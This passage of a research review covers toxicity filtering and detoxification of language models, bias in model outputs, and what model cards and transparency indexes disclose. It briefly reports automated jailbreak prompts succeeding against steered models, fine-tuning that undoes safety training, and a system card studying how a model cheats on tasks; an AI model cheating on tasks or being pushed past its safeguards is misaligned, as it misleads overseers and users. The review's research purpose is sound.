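| C4 | No | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Scores above 0.2 removed | No | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Scores above 0.1 removed | No | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Scores above 0.05 removed | No | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| C4 | Yes | 100% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Scores above 0.05 removed | Yes | 22% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The output filter alone did better than removing 78% of the training documents. A deployer with access only to the model's interface could have used it, but would have had to generate up to four answers for each one shown.

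The two studies also show that readers of a model card can't tell from the threshold alone how much data the developer removed. Longpre and colleagues removed 24% of their data with a threshold of 0.5, but Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more. The word list accounts for some of the difference, and the two teams may have scored long pages or counted the data differently.

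### Who loses when a developer filters

The strictest filter in the experiment by Welbl and colleagues left the model only about as good at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The filtered model's loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. Human raters noticed little difference in grammar or clarity.

Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414), but after filtering it was worse at the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened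 the gap.

A developer that judged its progress by toxicity scores could miss this. After strong detoxification, most outputs that Perspective still rated as very likely to be toxic were harmless according to human raters. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might do little more than teach the model to avoid the subject.

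Welbl and colleagues also warn against relying on loss to detect such harm. Suppose an output filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered system will then produce any given text at least ε times as often as the original model did. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most

(1/*n*) × ln(1/ε)

If the filter rejected 99% of texts that mentioned a woman, the loss on a 100-token text about a woman would rise by no more than 0.046. That is about a quarter of the increase that the strictest data filter caused on the least toxic documents. A small gap in loss between groups therefore doesn't rule out bias, although a large gap is evidence of it.

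Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar losses with methods that a deployer could apply to a finished model. They tested four methods on GPT-2: fine-tuning it on non-toxic comments, steering it with a classifier, combining it with a second model trained on non-toxic text, and filtering its output. Wang and colleagues cite this study as evidence about filtering training data, but none of the four methods changes the pretraining data. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's loss, or roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between. Steering multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

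Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting of the second-model method, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 tweets found that all the detoxified models tended to change the subject after a prompt in African American English. A user who wrote in the dialect might have to switch to standard English to get a sensible answer.

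Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels used to train classifiers. Raters unfamiliar with the dialect mark it as rude, and much real abuse mentions minorities, which is why Jigsaw's classifier misjudged the word "gay". This suggests that a developer with a fairer classifier could remove abuse while losing less of the other text. Both studies date from 2021, and a modern language model may well judge context better than the classifiers they used.

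### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a developer might be better off with more toxic data. They started from the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in a space of numbers. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some concepts must overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of concept *i*, whose direction is the unit vector v_i, as

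E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other concepts *j*

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with one of them. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement can't be lower than √((*N* − *M*)/((*N* − 1)*M*)). For the 12 artificial concepts that the researchers trained a tiny model to represent in four dimensions, that minimum is 0.43. When one group of concepts was rare in the training data, its entanglement was unusually high, and it fell as the researchers added more examples. If toxicity is similarly rare in filtered web text, pushing a model away from toxicity could also push it away from unrelated concepts that share the same direction.

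To test this on language, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters. Each version got the same amount of text from C4, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. They trained each version twice. Keeping the amount of clean text constant matters because otherwise any damage could have come from having less of it.

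Simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity were slightly but reliably better at detecting toxic text in the version trained on 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. The researchers then used such classifiers to steer the model. They picked the 30 parts whose activity best revealed toxicity and shifted that activity in the harmless direction as the model wrote. For the table, they used 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen, which contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, the set of web sentences from Gehman and colleagues. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text shows how much the model's general ability declined.

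| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, asked to be respectful | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| Toxicity scores attached to training text | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| Toxicity described in words in training text | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |
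| 10% 4chan | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, asked to be respectful | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model when neither was treated, but less toxic whenever both received the same treatment. This was true even when the treatment was only a polite instruction in the prompt, which anyone can write.

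Comparing the models at the same steering strength slightly favors the 4chan model, because steering often reduced its general ability more. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). With strong steering, the 4chan model was hardly ever toxic, but its perplexity was almost double that of an untreated clean model.

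Developers rarely steer their models this way, so Li and colleagues also tried two common post-training methods, supervised fine-tuning (copying good example answers) and direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers).

| Share of 4chan | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | Preferences, ToxiGen | Preferences, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
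| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

The toxic data helped fine-tuning only a little but helped preference learning a lot, and the loss rose by only 0.02 as the share of toxic data increased from 0% to 10%. The gain with preference learning is arguably the paper's most useful result, since the method requires no special access while the model is running. Returns diminished beyond 10% or 15% toxic data, and with steering the model became more toxic again above 10%.

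The researchers also attacked the models with 200 automatically optimised prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models without steering. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The difference between the two models with strong steering is 15 prompts, which could be due to chance.

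These are small models trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens. They scored between 31% and 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. All the toxic text came from a single forum, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right amount for their own models by experiment. Li and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective and didn't test whether the models treated job applicants or speakers of a dialect fairly. The experiment undermines the assumption that removing racist posts from training data always produces a less toxic product, but it doesn't show that a developer should add them.

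### Rewriting, labelling and larger experiments

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained slightly larger models (1.7 billion parameters) on far more text (600 billion tokens). They used classifiers to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and compared deleting the unsafe pages with several ways of using them. They then gave every model ordinary safety training, after which all of them refused nearly every harmful request. Next they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, as a deployer with no harmful intent might, and tested them again.

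| Pretraining data | Harmful requests obeyed after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of moderately unsafe pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals based on the worst pages added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Unsafe text labelled, and labels used when generating | about 8% |

Deleting unsafe pages made the model worse, which fits the findings of Li and colleagues. Putting the information back in a safer form helped, and labels helped most. The researchers labeled unsafe passages by inserting a special marker throughout them during pretraining. When the finished model writes, the software considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Adding the marker only during fine-tuning left the figure at around 30%, so a deployer couldn't simply have added this protection afterwards.

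Rewriting also has drawbacks. Maini and colleagues rewrote a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child that the picture shows "a very painful part of our history". The original caption was a historical record rather than abuse, but the opening of the new version mentions neither Duluth nor 1920.

Other researchers have tried to keep more of the meaning. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) reports that a capable general-purpose model can rewrite toxic text without special training. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, generated several versions of each toxic passage and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with similar meaning. They fine-tuned existing models, including three with about seven billion parameters, on the rewrites. In an older model, GPT2-XL, the chance of at least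 one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.42 to 0.18. But they used the same classifier to choose the rewrites and to score the models, so human readers might find a smaller improvement. They also didn't pretrain a model on rewritten text.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the data from Maini and colleagues to study timing. They trained models only on safe pages for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and labels. With ordinary text generation, the base models that saw only safe pages throughout were the least safe, and those that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest. Introducing the material earlier also made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart inside the model, much as Li and colleagues had found with 4chan. This study shares several researchers,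 data and a model design with that of Maini and colleagues, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

Filtering has worked much better against specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biology that could help someone build a weapon, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining data. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered models on general tests. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, so the main drawback of filtering is the loss of the removed text.

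O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtered models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt through further training than unfiltered ones. They suggest that developers can filter out precise knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, whereas toxicity is a general tendency that doesn't depend on any particular fact. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why filtering has worked for virology but been disappointing for toxicity.

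The newer work therefore supports the earlier finding that deletion alone is a poor remedy for toxicity, and rewriting and labelling look like promising alternatives. It doesn't confirm that adding 4chan would help a large model, since none of these teams tried it. Their models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and obeying a harmful request is a different fault from producing a slur. Developers can combine measures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that filtered out sexual material and personal data before pretraining, then trained a separate copy of the model for safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final version.

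### When keeping toxic text is defensible

A developer might keep toxic text because a filter would also remove medical pages and minority dialects, because the model needs to recognise abuse, or because post-training will work better if the model has seen such text. The experiments give some support to each reason, so the presence of toxic text in the training data is not enough to show that the developer was negligent. A developer can also remove toxic text carelessly, for example with a word list like the one used for C4, which removed harmless pages too.

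Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a "Data Safety Report Card" showing how much of its text is unsafe and in what way. But in their experiment, the model trained only on pages scored 0, which would earn the cleanest possible report card, obeyed harmful requests most often. To judge a developer's decision to keep unsafe text, a reader would also need to know why the developer kept it, what it did next and how the finished model behaved.

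The defence also depends on somebody doing the detoxifying. Imagine that the developer of the 10% 4chan model releases it untreated, with open weights and a model card that recommends weak steering. Let *s* be the share of the model's use in which a deployer follows the advice. From the figures of Li and colleagues, the average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts would be

46.08 − 25.99*s* for the 4chan model, and
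31.15 − 6.32*s* for the clean model.

The 4chan model does better only if *s* is above about 76%. On ToxiGen, the threshold is about 29%. The calculation is crude because it assumes that deployers of both models would steer equally often, but it shows how much the case for training on toxic data can depend on what readers of a model card do.

The developer could avoid the problem by detoxifying the model before release. If it keeps the model on its own computers, every user then gets the treated version. If it publishes the weights, a deployer can still undo the treatment, perhaps by accident, as the mathematics training did in the experiment by Maini and colleagues. A developer that publishes the untreated model with an accurate card leaves detoxification to deployers. Any deployer who skips it will get output that scores 48% higher for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts than if the developer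 had left 4chan out.

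## What do model cards say about training data and bias?

Deployers can act on a warning about toxic training data only if the developer has written one. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models uploaded to Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 43% had a model card, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers searched the 32,111 cards for keywords to see which of the standard sections developers had filled in. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations. Developers used the training section more often to give technical settings (39.5% of these sections) than to describe the data (32.7%). They mentioned a weakness in the data, such as bias or narrow coverage, in 30.1% of the limitations sections, or about 5% of all cards. One typical warning is that the training text "may contain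 all sorts of biases".

Developers of popular models documented them more fully. Among the 100 most-downloaded models with cards, 39% had a limitations section. 47% had an evaluation section, compared with 15.4% of all cards. But the evaluation sections tended to give one average for a whole test set, which can hide faults like those in Perspective. Limitations sections were also becoming rarer over time. Environmental impact sections were becoming more common, but about 85% of them were generated by software.

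*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined a much larger collection, the 450,000 cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% mentioned any risks, and 96% of those repeated another card's risk text exactly. Removing these duplicates left 2,672 distinct risk texts, or about one for every 170 cards.

Copying a warning from the original model's card is sometimes reasonable. Many models on the site are adapted from a few popular ones, and a version of a biased model may well have the same bias. But further training can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, as it did when Maini and colleagues taught their models mathematics. A copied warning describes the original model, and readers can't tell whether anyone tested the new one.

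### Counting words in popular cards

Most of those 450,000 models have few users, so their poor cards may not matter much. Chae and colleagues looked only at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, using the cards that were online on January 11, 2026. Nearly all had a card, and 376 had a field specifically about safety. They also searched the cards for words from twelve lists based on a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found a word from the harmful bias list in 183 cards, or 37%.

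A developer counted toward the 37% if a single word from the lists appeared anywhere in the card, so the figure does not measure how many developers explained how their models were biased. Many of the words also have unrelated meanings. "Bias", for example, is the name of a kind of parameter in a neural network. The table gives some words from the lists, with invented phrases that would count.

| Category | Word on the list | A phrase that would count |
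|---|---|---|
| Harmful bias | bias | "The attention layers use a bias term" |
| Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | any word beginning "capabilit" | "Excellent coding capabilities" |
| Information security | availability | "Check the availability of a larger version" |
| Environmental impact | any word beginning "environment" | "Install it in a Python environment" |
| Obscene or abusive content | synthetic | "We trained the model on synthetic data" |

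The search could also miss a useful card, since neither "toxic" nor "fairness" is on any of the lists. But most cards that discuss fairness at length probably also use the word "bias", so the count of 183 is more likely too high than too low.

Chae and colleagues don't treat their counts as a measure of quality. They complain that developers often write disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" without describing what they tested, what went wrong or under what conditions. A reader can't check such a warning or use it to plan a test.

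Chae and colleagues also found that a model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these words its card contained, so a deployer can't assume that a very popular model has a careful card. Liang and colleagues had found better cards among popular models, but they compared the top 100 with everything else on the site, while Chae and colleagues compared popular models with one another. The crude word count may also have hidden a weak relationship.

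The company that made the model mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the words, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. When someone compares two models by their cards, the one with fewer warnings may look safer only because its developer wrote less.

### Use policies, licences and ancestry

A developer can also use a card to tell people what they mustn't do with a model. Only 106 of the 500 cards referred to an acceptable use policy. 307 of the models had permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, which let people use a model for almost any purpose.

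A model's card, licence and usage policy can contradict each other. Qwen models made up about 19% of the sample, and most have the Apache licence. Alibaba's usage policy for them covers high-risk uses, but it is on a separate website and the model cards don't mention it. A company could download a Qwen model to rank job applicants, read the card and the licence carefully, and never learn that the policy exists. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence would often override the policy anyway, and that US courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a user had no real notice of.

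Model cards also leave out much about the other models used in training. Developers often train a model on text written by another model, or use another model to judge its answers, but they rarely disclose this in a standard way. A deployer then can't tell whether a model's opinions and refusals came from its own developer or from another company's system, and has no warning of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's output even when that output seems unrelated to them.

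Chae and colleagues propose a template that would fix this. Developers would list which models generated the training data, which ones judged the answers and how much of the data came from each. They would also tick a box if they had tested for bias by race, gender or age. Numerical test results are optional, though, because the researchers consider a model's origins more important than its benchmark scores. The opposite priority seems better for an employer worried about bias in hiring, since a model's origins don't reveal which applicants it will favour.

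### Why the counts differ

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards for many kinds of models. It rated each card's coverage of each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, which is more informative than a keyword search. About 60% of the cards covered bias and fairness, but often superficially. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, performance and computing needs.

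They also found 947 different section names in the cards they studied, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. This makes cards hard to compare. It also means that a keyword search for standard sections, such as the one by Liang and colleagues, may miss a good discussion under an unusual heading.

| Source | Sample | What counted | Share of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
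| Rao and colleagues | 450,000 cards, July 2024 | Any text about risks | 14%, mostly copied |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 varied cards, 2025 | Any mention of bias or fairness | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, January 2026 | One word from a list about bias | 37% |

The higher figures in the later rows don't show that cards have improved. The first two teams counted almost everything on the site, including models that hardly anyone uses, and the other two chose smaller samples and counted different things.

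### What the linked documents add

Developers may put the details outside the model card and link to them. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) followed the links from the cards of 26 open-weight models that can write code. They collected 77 documents in August 2026, including technical papers, dataset descriptions and GitHub pages.

The researchers chose 20 ethical topics, such as fairness, consent and pay, and used a language model to answer five questions about how each document treated each topic. Does the document mention the topic? Does it go beyond a bare assertion? Does it name something specific? Could an outsider identify that thing? Is there evidence to check, such as a figure or a link? The score is the number of "yes" answers before the first "no". A document that mentions fairness only in a general disclaimer might get 1, and one with checkable test results would get 5. The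 score measures how specific the disclosure is, not how well the developer behaved. In a sample of 230 cases, the language model's score matched that of human readers about 76% of the time.

The cards scored 1.77 on average and the technical papers 2.47. The researchers then took each model's best score on each topic across all its documents.

| Topic | Card alone | Card and linked documents |
|---|---|---|
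| Fairness | 1.15 | 3.15 |
| Representation of different groups | 3.38 | 4.31 |
| Consent of the people whose data was used | 0.50 | 1.08 |
| Privacy and security | 0.77 | 2.58 |
| Average of all 20 topics | 1.77 | 2.82 |

Adding documents cannot lower a score calculated this way, but the fairness score rises substantially. Studies based only on the cards therefore underestimate what developers have published. They may still show roughly what a busy deployer sees, since few people choosing a model will read a long technical paper to find one table about bias.

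Part of the gap comes from what developers call a model card. OpenAI also gives that title to its separate paper on gpt-oss, its open-weight model. The model's short card on Hugging Face scored 13 out of 95, one of the lowest totals in the study. With the linked documents, the total rose to 38, including full marks for fairness. StarCoder and Olmo 3.1 also got full marks for fairness, while Kimi K2.7 Code, Qwen3-Coder and three DeepSeek coding models got zero even after the researchers followed the links.

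Information about the training data was harder to find. Hugging Face has a field where developers can list a model's datasets, but it was empty for 17 of the 26 models. Six of the nine models with an entry had been trained to follow instructions, and for five of those the developer listed only the post-training data. To learn about the much larger pretraining collection, a reader had to look up the base model, and sometimes that model's own base model.

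Some links led to the wrong information. The GitHub pages linked from two older Qwen cards now describe Qwen3. StarCoder and StarCoder2 share a page that describes the data for both. StarCoder was trained only on code with permissive licences, while StarCoder2 was also trained on code with no licence. The automatic reader scored StarCoder using the description of StarCoder2's data, and a person in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

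### What the largest companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the biggest survey of companies rather than cards. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models as of May 2025. They counted anything the companies had made public, including reports that seven of them wrote specially for the index. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but the researchers had made the questions stricter, and 55 were new. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), adds that only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to write a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

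Twelve of the questions are about how a company acquired its data, such as which public datasets it used most. Five are about the data's properties: its size, its languages, its subject matter, whether outsiders can inspect it and whether they could recreate it. The table shows the share of points that eight of the companies earned, with the averages for all 13.

| Company and model | Acquiring data | Properties of data | Risks | Acceptable use policy |
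|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average of 13 | 31% | 15% | 32% | 69% |

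On average, the companies were far more open about what their customers may not do than about what was in the data. A company worried about being held responsible for misuse has an obvious reason to list forbidden uses. Describing the data can bring legal trouble, and Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from doing it. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Still, IBM got every point for data, so a company can disclose far more than most do.

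A company could get a perfect score for data without disclosing how much of its text was toxic. The index has 20 questions about data, including three about how the company processed it, but none covers toxicity levels. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, earned 92% for how it acquired its data and 0% for the data's properties, so a reader could learn where the text came from but not how much there was or in which languages.

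Developers who publish a model's weights don't always publish its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it compares came with the "data recipe" that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public model whose makers released the weights, the data and the training code, so at least some developers can do this.

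The companies have published newer cards since May 2025. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents for five models from that year and found large differences in emphasis. Google's Gemini 3 card had detailed sections on training data. OpenAI gave most space to safety tests of GPT-5, including tests by outside organisations for biological and cyber risks. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 was the most detailed about the model's behaviour, with studies of how it cheats on tasks and acts as an agent. Meta covered Llama 4's environmental footprint and safeguards, and xAI concentrated on which requests Grok 4.1 refuses. An employer might read a long document about safety tests and still not learn whether the model treats job applicants fairly.

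Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models on how complete their documentation was. They used three language models to judge the results of web searches, and weighted each topic by how important they thought it was. Tests for fairness and bias carry only 3 of the 100 points. xAI scored about 80%, near the top, but tied for last place with 14 out of 100 in the index by Wan and colleagues. The two teams looked at different versions of Grok, but much of the difference comes from what they scored. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 points to critical risks and safety tests, while Wan and colleagues gave 34 to data, computing power and the other resources used to build a model.

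In the summary of its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the two models "perform similarly to our previous models" on prompts about bias, among other subjects. This is useful to customers who know how the earlier models behaved, but other readers have to search a very long document for the figures. The summary isn't purely promotional, since Anthropic admits in the same paragraph that the models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm.

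Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely publish results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that the standardised data needed to track fairness over time doesn't exist. If two companies report different bias tests, a deployer can't use the results to decide which model is fairer.

### Would better cards make a difference?

A defender of model cards could reply that a developer who copies another developer's disclaimer hasn't tried what Mitchell and colleagues proposed, so the failure of that disclaimer is little evidence of whether the proposal works. IBM and the makers of StarCoder also show that some developers can disclose much more than the average.

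This is a good argument that cards are useful, but a weaker one that they are sufficient, because most developers have had years to write good cards voluntarily and haven't. It might take something else, such as a legal duty to publish data summaries or pressure from large customers, to make them do it.

There is a little evidence about what happens when cards improve. Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a card of about 600 words for each. This took about 40 minutes per model, which is long enough to collect existing information but probably not to run new tests for bias.

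The team uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. To stop the most popular models from dominating, they divided each model's downloads by its earlier average. The estimated effect is

(treated after − treated before) − (untouched after − untouched before)

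Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the untouched models, an estimated effect of −0.2 percentage points. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the untouched models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads and should have affected the untouched models too. So the evidence for a positive effect comes from 16 models.

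Even a reliable increase in downloads wouldn't show that cards reduce harm. If a developer discloses a serious bias, ideally fewer people would download the model for tasks where the bias matters. More downloads might mean that the cards made the models easier to use, or that people trusted the models more because they looked professional. The result does suggest that developers could have a selfish reason to write better cards.

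Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, a system that drafts a risk report by searching the 2,672 distinct cards and 649 reports of real incidents for relevant problems and remedies. It then sorts the risks by how someone might use the model. The researchers chose this format after working with 16 developers, who wanted risks that were specific, clearly ranked and tied to real uses.

In the first study, 50 developers had to argue for adopting a model in a hiring system. They compared a RiskRAG report with an ordinary model card, and 74% preferred the report for the task. They also rated it higher on all five qualities the researchers had set out to improve, including how practical its remedies were.

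The second study had 115 participants: 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media workers. They chose between two models for tasks in the media industry and explained their choice. With the RiskRAG reports, all three groups gave better arguments and decided more cautiously. They also preferred the reports to ordinary cards.

These results are encouraging, especially since most participants in the second study weren't developers. But the researchers measured only preferences and reasoning. Nobody deployed the chosen models, so the studies can't show whether fewer people would have been harmed. The ordinary cards were also a weak basis for comparison. And because RiskRAG draws on existing cards and past incidents, it can produce a clear, well-organised report even if nobody has measured the model's bias.

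A measurement makes a warning much more useful. Suppose that a card for GPT-3.5 had contained the sentence "This model may produce biased content." An employer would have had no idea whether that affected hiring, or which applicants would lose out. From the results of Gao and colleagues, the developer could instead have written:

> In 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the name, the model approved a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names.

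This gives the groups, the task, the test and the size of the error. Unlike the vague version, it lets an employer with 10,000 Black applicants estimate that the model would approve about 212 fewer interviews than if those applicants had White names. It also lets the employer look for a model with a smaller gap on the same test, or repeat the test after adapting the model to its own data.

The specific sentence could also mislead, because a reader might assume that everything it leaves out is fine. It covers names and interviews, but not dialect or pay. The template by Chae and colleagues has a space where developers list what they haven't tested or haven't tested enough. But developers can list only the gaps they have thought of, and at the time of GPT-3.5 even a conscientious developer might not have thought of dialect.

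## Do people who are told about a bias act differently?

A deployer that learns of a bias from a model card can choose another model, avoid using this one for certain decisions, or add a safeguard such as human review. A developer might discover a fault while writing the card and fix it before release. Researchers and journalists can repeat a published test and pressure a company whose results are bad.

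Researchers have mostly studied people who work with a biased system's output. These people usually can't replace the model or change its settings, so they can only try to be careful. Experiments on them are good evidence about a warning next to a chatbot's answer, but weaker evidence about a card that a company reads before it chooses a model.

### Engineers who had a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked whether documentation helps engineers notice, analyse and act on ethical problems in training data. She gave 23 engineers a problem to solve using a dataset with deliberate ethical faults and had them think aloud as they worked. Eleven also had a datasheet describing the dataset. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. Boyd published the experiment in 2021 as *Datasheets for Datasets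 Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*.

This is encouraging, because an engineer can't fix a problem she hasn't noticed. But 23 people is a small sample, and an engineer who says a dataset looks unfair may still train a model on it if she has a deadline and no other data.

Boyd's engineers read a datasheet that somebody else had written, and it is less clear that writing one has the same effect. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews in which 14 people at a large technology company answered questions from the datasheet by Gebru and colleagues. The participants didn't see what the questions had to do with responsible AI, and they struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know. This is evidence against the idea that filling in a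 form makes developers reflect, although people might take more care over a real release than over an interview.

A form can also narrow what people look for. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of tools for documenting datasets, cites findings that fairness toolkits help people find and reduce problems, but that users come to see only the problems the toolkit covers.

### A card for a child-protection classifier

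OpenAI (2026) published a model card on November 16 for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms already catch known images by comparing uploads with a database of digital fingerprints, but this can't detect new ones. The card reports how well the classifier works for children of different ages, races and sexes. Its main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups.

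In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card paper, praised the company for publishing these figures. They argue that a platform can use the figures to decide how high an image must score before the software flags it, and when a person should look at it. The figures can also show OpenAI and other developers what to fix, and research funders where to spend money. The researchers accept that disclosing failures can attract criticism and even lawsuits, which is one reason other companies have kept quiet, but hiding the gap would not protect any Black children.

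Several of the same people made the argument earlier in 2026, in Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety*. A team needs to know that its classifier does badly on certain images before it can plan for that weakness, for example by adding other safeguards or sending those images to human reviewers.

I find this convincing as an account of what a good card makes possible, but the praise appeared only eight days after the card, so it isn't yet evidence that the card has protected anyone. Some of the people praising the card also had a stake in its success. Mitchell helped to invent model cards, and her co-author Camille François works at ROOST, which built the classifier into its free moderation software at launch, as ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains.

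ROOST notes that the card also explains why precision (the share of flagged images that really show abuse) can be very different in a test and on a real platform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a test set that is half abuse, about 99% of flagged images show abuse. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 shows abuse, only about 0.9% of flagged images do, so reviewers would look at more than 100 harmless images for each abuse image. A platform that had seen only the 99% might report innocent users automatically.

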